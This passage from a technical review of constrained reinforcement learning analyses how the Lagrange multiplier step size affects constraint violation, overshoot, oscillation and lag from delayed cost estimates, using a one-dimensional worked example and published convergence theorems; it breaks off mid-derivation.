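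A similar argument gives a lower bound on the total violation. An update can raise λ by at most η_λ times the excess over the limit, so the excesses must add up to at least (λ_K − λ_0)/η_λ, without subtracting anything for iterations below the limit. Better policy training cannot avoid this if λ has to climb from zero to λ*, because only violations raise λ.

In the one-dimensional example, λ* is 0.7. Starting from zero with η_λ = 0.0005, λ reaches that value only after the violations, summed over updates, total 0.7/0.0005 = 1,400 units. With η_λ = 0.00005, the total is 14,000. If each update used 30 episodes, as in the Safety Gym experiments with the simpler robots, these totals would be 42,000 and 420,000 unsafe steps beyond the limit.

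The slower multiplier also takes much longer to bring the cost near the limit. Starting from 60, the cost comes within one unit of the limit after 110 updates at η_λ = 0.0005 and after nearly 1,400 at η_λ = 0.00005. A run of 10 million steps, at 30,000 steps per update, has only 333 updates. With the slower multiplier, that run would end with λ at 0.40 and the cost still at 40.

Starting λ closer to its final value reduces the signed total violation proportionally. If an earlier run on a similar task ended near λ = 0.5, for example, starting there lowers the total at η_λ = 0.0005 from 1,400 to 400. Starting too high, at λ = 0.9, gives a total of −400, which means that on balance the agent stays below the limit and gives up reward it could have earned.

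Even if λ starts at exactly the right value, 0.7, the cost still exceeds the limit for a while because the policy needs time to respond. When the cost starts at 60, the agent accumulates about 260 units above the limit and later the same amount below it, so the signed total is zero.

The lower bound also gives a minimum step size. Suppose an engineer will tolerate an average excess of one unit per update, or 333 units over the 333 updates. If λ starts at zero and has to reach 0.7, η_λ must be at least 0.7/333, or about 0.0021. Starting at 0.5 reduces the minimum to about 0.0006. Meeting this minimum may not be enough, because a multiplier that overshoots causes further violations.

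Dividing the budget by K shows that the average violation is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(η_λK). For any fixed η_λ, this bound falls to zero as the run gets longer, provided λ grows more slowly than K. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that the average cost satisfies the limit in an infinitely long run, assuming that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. The result also requires policy training to keep working, which their proof does not address. If the policy were stuck at a cost of 40, 15 above the limit, λ would rise by 15η_λ at every update and the average violation would stay at 15.

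### A bound that penalizes both extremes

If only the violation budget mattered, the largest possible η_λ would be best. Chen and colleagues derive an opposing term by adapting a standard argument from convex optimization, which tracks the squared distance between λ and λ* from one update to the next.

Let B be the largest possible violation in either direction. Let e_k be the policy's optimization error at update k, meaning the difference between the highest value of the Lagrangian at the current λ and the value the current policy achieves. The argument has three steps:

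1. Expanding the square shows that an update changes (λ − λ*)² by at most 2η_λ(λ − λ*)(J_C − d) + η_λ²B².
2. The current policy is one of the candidates in the maximum that defines D(λ*), so its Lagrangian at λ* cannot exceed D(λ*). It follows that (λ − λ*)(J_C − d) is at most e_k minus the dual gap, D(λ) − D(λ*).
3. The squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the dual gaps cannot add up to more than the initial distance, the B² terms and the optimization errors allow.

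Dividing by 2η_λK gives the bound:

average dual gap ≤ (λ_0 − λ*)²/(2η_λK) + η_λB²/2 + average of e_k

The best λ in the run has a gap, measured in units of reward, no larger than the average gap. The proof assumes only that costs are bounded and does not require the policy's weights to have a unique best setting for each λ.

The initial-distance term falls as η_λK grows, because λ has to travel from λ_0 to λ*. The term with B² rises with η_λ, because larger steps can carry λ further past λ*. Their sum is smallest at

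η_λ = |λ_0 − λ*| / (B√K)

where it equals |λ_0 − λ*|B/√K. A run a hundred times longer therefore calls for a multiplier step ten times smaller.

The next table applies this to the one-dimensional example with K = 10,000 updates, λ starting at zero, and B = 35, the violation at the start.

| η_λ | Initial-distance term | Step-size term | Sum | Violation needed to reach λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 1.225 | 0.012 | 1.237 | 35,000 |
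| 0.00005 | 0.490 | 0.031 | 0.521 | 14,000 |
| 0.0002 | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.245 | 3,500 |
| 0.0005 | 0.049 | 0.306 | 0.355 | 1,400 |
| 0.002 | 0.012 | 1.225 | 1.237 | 350 |

The formula requires λ*, which is unknown before training, but a wrong guess does moderate harm. A step twice or half the best value raises the sum by 25%, and a step ten times too large or too small raises it about fivefold. The choice of B matters in the same way. A Safety Gym episode can exceed a limit of 25 by as much as 975, and using 975 for B instead of 35 would make the recommended step 28 times smaller.

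The bound is very pessimistic for the smooth example. At η_λ = 0.00005 the remaining error in λ shrinks by about 0.26% per update, so almost nothing is left after 10,000 updates, but the bound still allows a gap of 0.521. For a dual function with a kink, the bound can be exact. In the two-action problem of the previous section, with η_λ = 0.1, λ alternates between 0.98 and 1.03. The dual gaps at these values are 0.01 and 0.015, and their average, 0.0125, equals the step-size term, 0.1 × 0.5²/2. The 1/√K rule is therefore safe when the shape of the dual function is unknown, but it is probably too cautious when the frontier of reward against cost is well curved.

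### The policy's lag

Timescale separation enters through the third term, the average of e_k. The other two terms would be the same if the policy responded perfectly to every λ, but a real policy takes only a limited step before λ changes.

Suppose that in the one-dimensional example the violation stays at 20 for a while and η_λ is 0.0005. Each update raises λ by 0.01, which lowers the policy response by 0.5. The policy closes a tenth of its gap per update, so its lag behind the response settles at 4.5 units of cost. The optimization error is then 0.01 × 4.5², or about 0.2. If η_λ is instead 0.00005, the lag is 0.45 and the error is about 0.002.

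The lag is proportional to the step-size ratio, and the error is proportional to the square of that ratio, as long as the policy step size stays fixed and λ changes steadily. In a finite run, the ratio only has to be small enough that the lag adds little to the other two terms. At the best step in the table, 0.0002, the lag adds about 0.03 to a sum of 0.245. A much smaller step would reduce an error that is already minor and increase the initial-distance term.

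If the curvature a is halved to 0.01, each change in λ moves the policy response twice as far, and the policy follows at half the speed. The error for η_λ = 0.0005 then rises from 0.2 to 1.8. On a task with a nearly straight frontier, such as Button, a step-size ratio that works elsewhere may therefore leave the policy far behind.

A slower multiplier cannot remove every kind of optimization error. If the policy settles in a local optimum two units of reward below the best response, e_k is at least 2 no matter how small η_λ is. Some error also remains when the neural network cannot represent the best policy.

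Chen and colleagues try to reduce e_k through the policy step size instead, adjusting it to the current λ. Their bounds on e_k depend on how far the policy is from its current best response. They do not bound this distance over the whole run, so the theorem gives no complete rate. They also assume that the Lagrangian, which training minimizes in their sign convention, is strongly convex in the policy weights, and they acknowledge that this is generally false in reinforcement learning. Their experiments add further terms to the multiplier update, so the results do not test the bound directly.

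### Why an arbitrarily small step looks attractive

A complete finite-time theorem must also bound the optimization error. Such theorems usually give a sample complexity, the number of environment steps needed to bring some error below a target ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving ε takes four times as much data if the complexity is ε⁻² and sixteen times as much if it is ε⁻⁴.

*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, NeurIPS 2024) is the most informative of these analyses for choosing η_λ. Its algorithm uses a natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. An inner loop estimates this gradient from fresh samples before every policy update. The multiplier then takes one step and stays between zero and a cap.

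Their intermediate result bounds the average error in the Lagrangian, and η_λ does not appear in it. As they remark, this bound alone would allow an arbitrarily small η_λ, but it does not ensure that the policy satisfies the constraint. The Lagrangian mixes reward and violation, and when λ is near zero it is almost entirely reward, so a policy that ignores the constraint can have a very small Lagrangian error.

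Mondal and Aggarwal then bound lost reward and violation separately. The bound on lost reward includes a term proportional to η_λ, so a smaller step improves it. The bound on violation includes the same term plus one proportional to 1/(η_λK), which is another form of the initial-distance term. If η_λ shrinks as 1/K, this second term stays constant and the guarantee on violation doesn't improve as K grows. If η_λ shrinks as K^−0.75, the term falls only as K^−0.25, and halving it takes sixteen times as many updates. The two terms balance when η_λ shrinks as 1/√K, the same rate as before.

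This also explains why small multiplier steps can look good on a plot of reward. An agent that exceeds its cost limit may earn more reward than any compliant policy could, so the plot shows no shortfall.

Their step sizes are constant within a run:

- The policy step is (1 − γ)²/((1 + λ_max)√K), where γ is the discount factor and λ_max is the cap on the multiplier.
- The multiplier step is λ_max(1 − γ)/√K.

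The multiplier step matches the earlier formula, |λ_0 − λ*|/(B√K), if the cap on λ replaces the unknown distance |λ_0 − λ*| and 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible discounted violation in that setting, replaces B. If the violation stayed at this maximum, λ would take √K updates to rise from zero to its cap.

Both steps shrink at the same rate, so the ratio of the multiplier's nominal step to the policy's stays fixed at λ_max(1 + λ_max)/(1 − γ). Since the cap λ_max is always at least 2, this ratio is at least 600 for γ = 0.99. This does not mean that λ moves hundreds of times faster than the policy, because the natural gradient has its own units. But the theorem still guarantees that the averages converge, so a finite-time guarantee doesn't need a ratio that tends to zero.

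An engineer who knows one policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin m can choose a cap above λ* without knowing λ* itself, because λ* is at most the largest possible gain in reward over that policy, divided by m. In the one-dimensional example, a policy with a cost of 5 has a margin of 20 and a reward of −30.25, and no policy has a reward above zero, so λ* is at most 30.25/20, or about 1.5. Mondal and Aggarwal set their cap at twice the general bound of this kind.

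The theorem's guarantee requires ε⁻² samples, which matches the known lower bound in its dependence on ε. The previous best result for policies with a general parameterization, such as neural networks, required ε⁻⁴. The theorem assumes that the policy is smooth and that the eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix, the matrix used for the rescaling, stay above a fixed positive constant. The errors also have a floor that depends on how well the network can represent the required policies.

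The theorem's constants are too large for planning a real run. For γ = 0.99, a margin of 10 and an error of 1 in a return that can reach 100, the explicit formula requires at least 360 billion policy updates, each of which needs many samples. The theorem is still useful for showing how η_λ should scale with K.

### Rates for three-timescale methods

The other finite-time results keep the classical ordering, in which both step sizes shrink during the run and the multiplier's shrinks faster than the policy's. They allow one update per environment step, without an inner loop.

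The exponents that Panda and Bhatnagar use for their constrained actor-critic algorithm (0.4, 0.6 and 1) give a complexity of ε^−2.5. The choice of exponents comes from a trade-off between three errors after t steps:

| Source of error | Size, ignoring logarithms | With these exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the critic | t^−(critic exponent) | t^−0.4 |
| Critic trailing the policy | t^−2(policy exponent − critic exponent) | t^−0.4 |
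| Policy trailing the multiplier | t^−(multiplier exponent − policy exponent) | t^−0.4 |

Lowering the policy exponent widens the gap between policy and multiplier but narrows the gap between policy and critic. Lowering the critic exponent restores that second gap but makes the critic noisier. With the multiplier exponent at its maximum of 1, the best choice of the other two makes all three errors decay with exponent 0.4, and no other choice makes the slowest error decay faster. The last error in the table is, up to a constant, the step-size ratio, which is about 0.004 after a million steps.

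The proof assumes a critic that is linear in fixed features, a smooth policy, and an environment in which the influence of the starting state decays geometrically under every policy. It bounds the smallest squared gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to the policy weights during the run, with each gradient taken at the current λ. It does not bound constraint violation. Panda and Bhatnagar point out that their rate equals the known rate for an unconstrained two-timescale actor-critic, so adding constraints does not worsen the rate. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because a nearly frozen multiplier would also do well by this measure.

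A rate of this kind fixes the exponents but not the constants, and the constants can determine whether the constraint is satisfied. Suppose the multiplier step in the one-dimensional example is c/k at update k, which has exponent 1 for any c, and the policy settles completely after each update. After a million updates, the cost is still about 49 with c = 0.0005, but within about 0.02 of the limit with c = 0.01.

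In a later paper, *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, Panda and Bhatnagar improve the rate to ε⁻². The policy is now the fastest variable, followed by the critic, and the multiplier is still the slowest, with exponent 1. The policy and critic both have exponent 0.5, and an extra factor of √log k on the policy step separates them. The rate therefore no longer suffers from a gap between their exponents, and there is more room between the policy and the multiplier. They describe the result as the best reported so far for any actor-critic or critic-actor method with several timescales.

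The extra factor grows very slowly. If the constants are equal, the policy step is 3.7 times the critic step after a million updates and reaches ten times the critic step only after about 10⁴³. The policy and critic satisfy the definition of separate timescales, but in any feasible run they move at comparable speeds.

The paper's claim to have both the ε⁻² rate and the asymptotic guarantee is slightly too strong. The rate holds at an exponent of exactly 0.5, but the classical conditions for the guarantee require an exponent above 0.5. An exponent of 0.51 would satisfy them and give a rate of about ε^−2.04, which is only slightly worse. The proof again assumes a linear critic and an environment that mixes quickly, and it bounds the critic's average squared error.

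| | Panda and Bhatnagar, actor-critic | Panda and Bhatnagar, critic-actor | Mondal and Aggarwal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy step | k^−0.6 | k^−0.5 × √log k | constant, proportional to 1/√K |
| Critic step | k^−0.4 | k^−0.5 | no critic |
| Multiplier step | k^−1 | k^−1 | constant, proportional to 1/√K |
| Multiplier step ÷ policy step | tends to zero | tends to zero | constant |
| Samples | ε^−2.5 | ε⁻² | ε⁻² |
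| What falls below ε | smallest squared policy gradient | average squared critic error | average lost reward and average violation, above a floor |

The sample complexities can't be compared directly because ε stands for different quantities. Under the actor-critic rate, halving the policy gradient itself, rather than its square, takes 32 times as much data. Only the analysis by Mondal and Aggarwal bounds both reward and violation, so it is the best guide to the multiplier step, even though its algorithm is the furthest from common practice.

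### Average policies and the final policy

The bounds on reward and violation from Chen and colleagues and from Mondal and Aggarwal apply to averages over all the policies in a run, but engineers usually deploy the last policy.

The average violation over a steady run can overstate how far the final policy is from the limit. At η_λ = 0.0005, the one-dimensional example accumulates 1,400 units of violation over 333 updates, an average of 4.2, but nearly all of it comes from the early updates and the final policy is almost exactly at the limit. In an oscillating run, such as the earlier one with a cost that alternates between 0 and 50, the average can understate the problem, because the final policy may be well over the limit.

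One way to make the average guarantee apply to the deployed agent is to save every policy and choose one at random at the start of each episode. The expected reward and cost then equal the averages over the run. This is rarely attractive because it requires storing hundreds of networks, including some from early in training that are known to be unsafe. The occupation-measure argument in the previous section shows that a single policy with the same averages must exist. Mondal and Aggarwal use this fact, but their algorithm does not construct the policy, and the network may be unable to represent it. Guarantees for the last policy usually require a modified update rule.

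When the agent learns in the real world, the total violation matters more than the average violation or the final policy. Under the 1/√K rule, the total in the one-dimensional example is 35√K, so planning for 10,000 updates instead of 100 raises it from 350 to 3,500, even though the average falls from 3.5 to 0.35. The longer run has a smaller multiplier step, so λ takes longer to reach 0.7 and the agent breaks the limit more often in the meantime. If each violation damages a robot or injures someone, the engineer should set η_λ based on the total violation that is acceptable and use the planned length of the run only as a secondary guide.

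## How the step-size ratio shapes overshoot and oscillation

The finite-run bounds cap the average violation, but they do not determine whether the cost climbs once and settles or keeps swinging across the limit. In the one-dimensional example, the path follows the equation for a weight on a spring, and its shape depends mostly on the step-size ratio, η_λ/η_θ.

### Two updates, one oscillator

Each update changes x and λ only a little, so it is reasonable to treat the number of updates as continuous time. Let a prime stand for a rate of change per update, and let e = x − d be the violation. Since λ* = a(x_u − d), the two updates become

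e′ = η_θ(λ* − λ − ae)

λ′ = η_λe

as long as λ stays above zero. Differentiating the top line gives e″ = −η_θλ′ − η_θae′. Replacing λ′ with η_λe then gives

e″ + η_θa e′ + η_θη_λ e = 0

This equation describes a damped oscillator, with the violation e as the displacement from equilibrium. The last term is the restoring force, because a violation raises λ and the higher λ pulls the cost back. The middle term is the damping, which comes from the curvature a. As cost climbs, the marginal reward from further cost falls, which slows the climb even before λ reacts.

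Engineers summarize such a system with its damping ratio, which compares the friction with the smallest friction that prevents ringing:

damping ratio = (a/2)√(η_θ/η_λ)

If the damping ratio is 1 or more, the cost crosses the limit at most once and then settles. If it is below 1, the cost keeps crossing the limit in swings that gradually shrink. The boundary is at

η_λ/η_θ = a²/4

With curvature a = 0.02, the boundary ratio is 0.0001, so for η_θ = 5 oscillation begins when η_λ exceeds 0.0005. Under the exact discrete updates, it begins at about 0.00053. Halving the curvature cuts the boundary ratio to a quarter. This sensitivity is a problem in practice because nobody knows a for a real task.

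The damping ratio depends on the two step sizes only through their ratio. Halving both leaves the shape of the cost curve unchanged but doubles the number of updates it takes. Raising the policy step size η_θ therefore reduces ringing, as lowering the multiplier step size does, but without slowing the multiplier. However, policy training becomes unstable if η_θ is too large.

### A slow, a medium and a fast multiplier

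Suppose the agent's cost starts low, perhaps because an untrained robot barely moves, and rises as the agent learns to earn reward. When the cost reaches the limit of 25, λ is still zero and the cost is rising by 3.5 per update. Without a multiplier, it would settle at 60, 35 above the limit. The table shows the results of running the two updates from that moment, with λ updated before x.

| | η_λ = 0.00005 | η_λ = 0.0005 | η_λ = 0.005 |
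|---|---|---|---|
| Step-size ratio | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Damping ratio | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Peak above the limit | 32.6, at update 37 | 26.0, at update 19 | 14.9, at update 8 |
| Later dip below the limit | none | none | 5.1, at update 29 |
| Highest λ (λ* is 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Updates until cost stays within 1 unit of the limit | 1,407 | 123 | 56 |
| Total excess over the limit | 14,000 | 1,400 | 210 |

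With the slow multiplier, the cost gets almost as high as it would with no multiplier. The violation then takes about 390 updates to fall to 37% of its size. At η_λ = 0.0005, the peak is lower and the cost returns to the limit without crossing it. The fast multiplier cuts the peak to less than half of the slow one's, but λ has reached 0.94 by the time the cost is back at 25. The cost therefore keeps falling to about 20, then rises to 1.7 above the limit and continues to oscillate.

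A faster multiplier lowers the first peak in cost but adds ringing. Lowering η_λ to stop the oscillation makes the first violation higher and longer, so overshoot and oscillation need different fixes, although they are often mentioned together. The overshoot of λ, unlike that of the cost, is zero up to the boundary and grows beyond it.

The earlier result that complete timescale separation removes overshoot holds for λ, and all the ringing disappears too, but the peak in cost gets worse. As the ratio goes to zero, that peak approaches the full 35 units, because the policy has time to settle at its response to λ = 0 before λ has moved.

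The ringing multiplier is the best of the three by most of these measures. Its total excess is about a seventh of the medium multiplier's, and its dip to 20 is harmless, though it gives up some reward. But the model assumes that λ responds to the exact cost of the current policy, and fast multipliers look considerably worse when there is measurement lag.

Past the boundary, the swings shrink by about 5% per update, a rate that depends only on η_θa. Raising η_λ further therefore makes the swings smaller and more frequent, but they don't die out in fewer updates. At η_λ = 0.05, the first peak in cost is 6.4 and a full cycle lasts 12 updates, while λ climbs to 1.21 and then drops to 0.32.

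That helps explain an experimental result that seems to contradict the model. Stooke and colleagues varied the multiplier step size on a task in which a four-legged robot walks to a series of goals. Larger steps made the cost oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared from the plots. The oscillations also get smaller and shorter in the model, and a brief swing of a few units would be hard to see in a noisy cost curve. Oscillations are easier to see in the multiplier. In another task, λ swung from one extreme to the other at the fastest setting, and the robot earned less reward.

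### Curvature in a real policy

The spring equation is not special to one dimension. In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the general version for neural networks that minimize an energy under a constraint. With the signs changed to suit reward maximization, and with the two step sizes put in, it reads

θ″ + η_θH θ′ + η_θη_λ(J_C − d)∇J_C = 0

Here the matrix H replaces the single number a. H is minus the Hessian of the Lagrangian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the policy parameters), so it measures how sharply the Lagrangian bends downwards in each direction. Reward and cost both contribute to H, with the cost weighted by λ, so the damping changes with λ.

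Platt and Barr prove convergence with an argument from physics. They add up a kinetic energy, which depends on how fast the parameters are moving, and a potential energy, which depends on the square of the violation. In the present notation the total is

E = ½|θ′|² + ½η_θη_λ(J_C − d)²

The equation of motion implies that E changes at the rate −η_θ θ′ᵀHθ′. If H is positive definite, meaning that the Lagrangian bends downwards in every direction, any movement reduces E. The parameters then come to rest where the policy meets the constraint, provided they stay bounded. This holds for every step-size ratio, however much the parameters oscillate first.

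They also describe how, as the constraint force gets stronger, damped oscillation sets in, then its frequency rises and convergence takes longer. The one-dimensional example reproduces the oscillation and its rising frequency but not the slower convergence, since its swings decay at the same rate throughout. A network has many directions with different curvatures, so there is no reason to expect a single decay rate.

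Platt and Barr's two test problems illustrate how strongly damping depends on curvature. The first is to find a short tour of a set of cities by stretching an elastic loop over them. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are piecewise linear, so the damping is always positive. The same constraint strength worked for 30 cities and for 240. The second is to recover a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column, from a noisy signal. This objective is linear, so it has no curvature, and the plain multiplier method produced oscillations that did not die down. Platt and Barr had to add a penalty term to damp them.

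Constrained reinforcement learning can resemble the second problem. Ding, Wei and colleagues pointed out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) that the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure for a fixed λ, but not concave in the policy. It therefore has no curvature in the occupancy measure, and its curvature in the policy can have the wrong sign.

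If a is zero in the one-dimensional example, the friction term disappears and the equation becomes e″ + η_θη_λe = 0, so the cost swings forever. A smaller step-size ratio makes the swings slower and, from the same starting point, larger. The two-action problem from the discussion of convergence proofs is an example. The best response in that problem jumped between the two actions, whereas a policy that takes small gradient steps would swing between them.

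A small positive curvature is only slightly better. With a = 0.002, a tenth of the usual value, oscillation begins at η_λ = 0.000005 instead of 0.0005. Above that value, the swings take about 140 updates to halve, so after a run of 333 updates they would still be more than a sixth of their original size. On a task like Button, whose frontier is nearly straight, tuning the ratio may therefore achieve little unless something else damps the swings.

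Negative curvature is worse because it makes the oscillations grow at every step-size ratio. Suppose that near a cost of 25, the reward rises at an increasing rate with cost. The best compliant policy still has a cost of 25, but the friction term has changed sign, so it amplifies the oscillations. The full frontier of reward against cost is concave and cannot have this shape, but gradient training follows the local landscape of one network, which can have negative curvature.

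### Large steps and the order of the updates

The spring equation assumes smooth motion, but real training moves in discrete steps. Overshoot and oscillation therefore also depend on the size of those steps and on whether the policy update uses the new λ or the old one.

In the table, the policy update uses the newly computed λ, which optimization researchers call alternating updates. With simultaneous updates, the policy step uses the previous λ, and both steps start from the same state. This happens when a program updates the policy first and then updates λ from the same batch of episodes, an order that OmniSafe's guide would allow.

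For the one-dimensional example, the effect on the ringing is easy to calculate. Each update multiplies the size of the swings by

√(1 − η_θa) with alternating updates

√(1 − η_θa + η_θη_λ) with simultaneous updates

The extra term counteracts the damping. At η_λ = 0.005, simultaneous updates raise the first peak from 14.9 to 16.2 and deepen the dip from 5.1 to 7.4. When η_λ equals a, which is 0.02 here, the two terms cancel and the swings never shrink; above that value, the swings grow. Alternating updates remain stable in this example up to η_λ = 0.76, nearly forty times as high as the limit for simultaneous updates.

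Without curvature (a = 0), the alternating factor is exactly 1 and the simultaneous factor is always above 1, so simultaneous updates diverge however small the steps are. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) cite a similar general result by Gidel and colleagues that simultaneous gradient steps diverge and alternating steps stay bounded on smooth games that are linear in each player's variable. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend alternating updates for Lagrangian training, partly because they require no extra computation. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the program can compute the violation once, update λ, and reuse the same gradients of reward and cost in the policy step.

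This advantage depends on the policy reacting to a violation within the same iteration, so a cost estimate that is several updates old removes it.

### When λ starts too low or too high

The spring equation also assumes that λ can take any value and that the policy responds to it from the beginning, but neither assumption is quite true.

The projection holds λ at zero while the cost is below the limit, even when the cost is clearly rising toward it. This delays the first response.

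Removing the projection for this reason would be a mistake. If the agent started at a cost of zero with η_λ = 0.005 and no projection, λ would fall to −0.31 while the cost climbed towards 25. λ would then have to rise back to zero before it could penalize the cost, which would peak 21 above the limit instead of 15 with the projection.

The opposite problem can arise after a long violation, when the running sum leaves λ so large that it pushes the policy's cost well below the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues also call this overshoot, but in the terms used here, λ overshoots λ* while cost falls below the limit.

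A high damping ratio does not prevent overshoot if λ builds up while the policy is stuck. Suppose η_λ = 0.0005, the setting that produced no ringing in the table, and the policy is stuck at a cost of 40, perhaps because the robot has not yet discovered that it can drive around a hazard. Each update raises λ by 0.0075, so λ rises from zero to 1.2 after 160 updates. The robot then finds the way around, and the policy begins to respond as usual. The cost reaches the limit within five updates, but λ is still far above 0.7, so the cost keeps falling to about 6. It stays more than one unit below the limit for over 110 updates, and the agent loses reward throughout. If λ had been 0.7 when the robot found the route, the cost would have dipped only 2 below the limit.

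The longer the policy stays stuck, the larger the excess in λ. The step-size ratio describes how λ and the policy interact while both are changing, but here only λ was changing. A smaller η_λ or a cap on λ would reduce the build-up, though the cap has to stay above λ*.

Sohrabi and colleagues show overshoot outside reinforcement learning, in a task that limits how many connections a neural network may keep. The best networks use all the connections allowed, but the standard multiplier grew too large while the network was initially over the limit and drove the number of connections well below it.

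In 2022, Gallego-Posada and colleagues proposed one remedy, dual restarts, which discard the accumulated total by resetting λ to zero as soon as the policy strictly satisfies the constraint. This suits a constraint that the policy will keep satisfying without a penalty. It would be harmful in the one-dimensional example, where λ* is 0.7 and a multiplier of zero lets the cost rise above the limit again. With η_λ = 0.005, the first dip below the limit would reset λ and return the run to the start of the table, so the cost would climb to about 15 above the limit roughly every 21 updates, indefinitely. Sohrabi and colleagues raise the same objection and add that a noisy estimate can trigger a restart while the true cost is still over the limit.

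### How much timescale separation is enough

In the classical proofs, the step-size ratio tends to zero. But the oscillator's swings die out at any ratio if the curvature is positive and the steps are small, which suggests that convergence doesn't require the ratio to vanish. A general theorem supports this, within limits.

*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) studies two players who take gradient steps in opposite directions on the same function. In constrained training, λ minimizes and the policy maximizes. The paper's timescale parameter τ is the policy step size divided by the multiplier step size, the inverse of the ratio used here, so a large τ means a slow multiplier.

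They prove that a resting point is stable for every τ above some finite value τ* if and only if it is a strict local minmax equilibrium. For a Lagrangian, this has two parts besides a zero gradient:

- The policy is at a strict local maximum of the Lagrangian for the current λ, with downward curvature in every direction.
- Once the policy's response is taken into account, the Lagrangian curves upwards in λ. This is the local version of the dual function having a well-defined minimum.

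The one-dimensional example satisfies both conditions, since the curvature in x is −0.02 and the dual function's second derivative is 50. With one variable on each side, Fiez and Ratliff's stability test requires a two-by-two matrix to have a positive determinant and a positive trace. Here they are τ and 0.02τ, which are positive for every τ above zero. The threshold τ* is therefore zero, and stability in continuous time requires no timescale separation. Discrete updates also require small enough steps. Fiez and Ratliff's formula for the largest stable step gives η_λ < 0.02 for simultaneous updates, which agrees with the calculation above.

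A problem can need a τ* above zero when the minimizing player's own curvature is negative in one direction. On its own, that player would move away from the solution, so the maximizing player must respond quickly enough to prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, the point becomes stable only when the maximizing player is more than twice as fast. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so λ has no negative curvature to overcome.

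The "only if" half of the theorem is the more useful one for constrained training. When the policy is not at a local maximum of the Lagrangian, slowing the multiplier cannot make the point reliably stable. In the one-dimensional example with negative curvature, the trace is negative for every τ. An engineer who keeps reducing η_λ to stop growing oscillations may be trying to fix a problem that the ratio does not control.

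The theorem also extends to noisy gradients. The policy and the multiplier can share one shrinking step-size schedule, with their steps in a fixed ratio, whereas classical results require that ratio to tend to zero. Fiez and Ratliff regard this as a practical gain, because learning tends to stall when the separation between the steps keeps growing.

*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) relates the τ needed in the worst case to the condition number κ, which is an upper bound on all the second derivatives divided by the smallest curvature of the fast player. A τ of 2κ is enough for convergence near a solution, and for some functions a τ of κ or less fails. The function used to prove this failure again has negative curvature in the slow variable, so the lower limit does not carry over to a Lagrangian.

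In the one-dimensional example κ is 1/0.02 = 50, because the largest second derivative is the coupling of 1 between x and λ. A τ of 100 is then sufficient for convergence, which corresponds to a step-size ratio of 0.01. At that ratio the damping ratio is only 0.1, and each swing is about three quarters as large as the one before. Preventing oscillation would require a τ of at least 10,000, or 4κ². A step-size ratio that guarantees convergence can therefore be a hundred times too high to prevent oscillation, so a convergence theorem alone does not justify a multiplier step meant to avoid it.

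Too much separation is also a problem because it can slow convergence. The number of updates in Li and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to τ. They tested this on randomly generated quadratic functions with κ = 100. Raising τ above 2κ slowed convergence, and at 200κ the slow player hardly moved for the first 1,000 updates. A τ far below 2κ converged fastest on one function but diverged on another.

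All these guarantees are local, meaning they apply only once the policy and λ are close to the solution. Fiez and Ratliff note that the region where they hold could be arbitrarily small. The guarantees also don't rule out limit cycles, which are loops that the two players can follow indefinitely without approaching a resting point. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) likewise describes local convergence, with suitable step sizes, as the best one can hope for in general games of this type. A constrained agent usually starts far from the solution, with an untrained policy and λ = 0, so these theorems don't cover the first peak in cost, where most of the violation in the table occurs.

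## How noisy and late cost estimates delay the multiplier

The oscillator in the previous section responds to the exact cost of the current policy. A real program must estimate this cost from a limited number of episodes, and the estimate may describe a policy from several updates ago. The measurement lag is the number of policy updates by which the estimate trails the current policy. Lag removes damping, and faster policy learning does little to restore it. Noise in the estimate makes λ wander around λ*. An estimate that is too low on average moves the point where training settles.

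### Where the lag comes from

On-policy methods such as PPO collect new episodes with the current policy before every update. If the cost estimate averages only those episodes, it has no lag. Updating the policy before λ adds a lag of one update.

Many programs also average past cost estimates. Suppose each update produces one estimate and the program adjusts λ using the mean of the last w. These estimates range in age from 0 to w − 1 updates, so their average age is (w − 1)/2. A window of 9 therefore lags by 4 updates. If the cost is falling by 2 units per update, the average is 8 units too high.

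Exponential smoothing keeps a running value instead:

smoothed cost ← β × smoothed cost + (1 − β) × new estimate

An estimate that is j updates old has weight (1 − β)β^j, so the average lag is β/(1 − β) updates. This is 9 updates for β = 0.9 and 19 for β = 0.95.

Some programs take the estimate from a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost. If each update closes 5% of the gap between its predictions and the current policy's true costs, the critic also lags by 19 updates, by the same arithmetic as for β = 0.95. In the classical proofs, the critic learns faster than the policy and the multiplier, which avoids this lag.

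Off-policy methods store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, often updating the policy after every environment step. With updates this frequent, an episode's total cost is out of date by the time the episode ends. Over a 1,000-step episode, the policy changes about 1,000 times, so the costs in the total are on average 500 updates old. The next total isn't available for another 1,000 updates, and by then the average age has grown to 1,500.

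Replayed data can be older still. If the buffer holds everything since the start of training, the average age of its contents is half the length of the run so far. A cost critic partly corrects for this by estimating the cost the current policy would incur from the stored states, but the states still come from older policies.

Lags in successive stages add up. If a critic's cost estimates lag by 19 updates and are then averaged over a window of 9, which adds a lag of 4, the estimate used to update λ is 23 updates old on average.

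### How lag removes damping

With a lag of τ updates, the multiplier responds to an old violation:

λ′(t) = η_λ e(t − τ)

The oscillator equation becomes

e″ + η_θa e′ + η_θη_λ e(t − τ) = 0

For a short lag, the old violation is approximately the current one minus τ times its rate of change, e − τe′. Substituting this gives

e″ + η_θ(a − η_λτ) e′ + η_θη_λ e = 0

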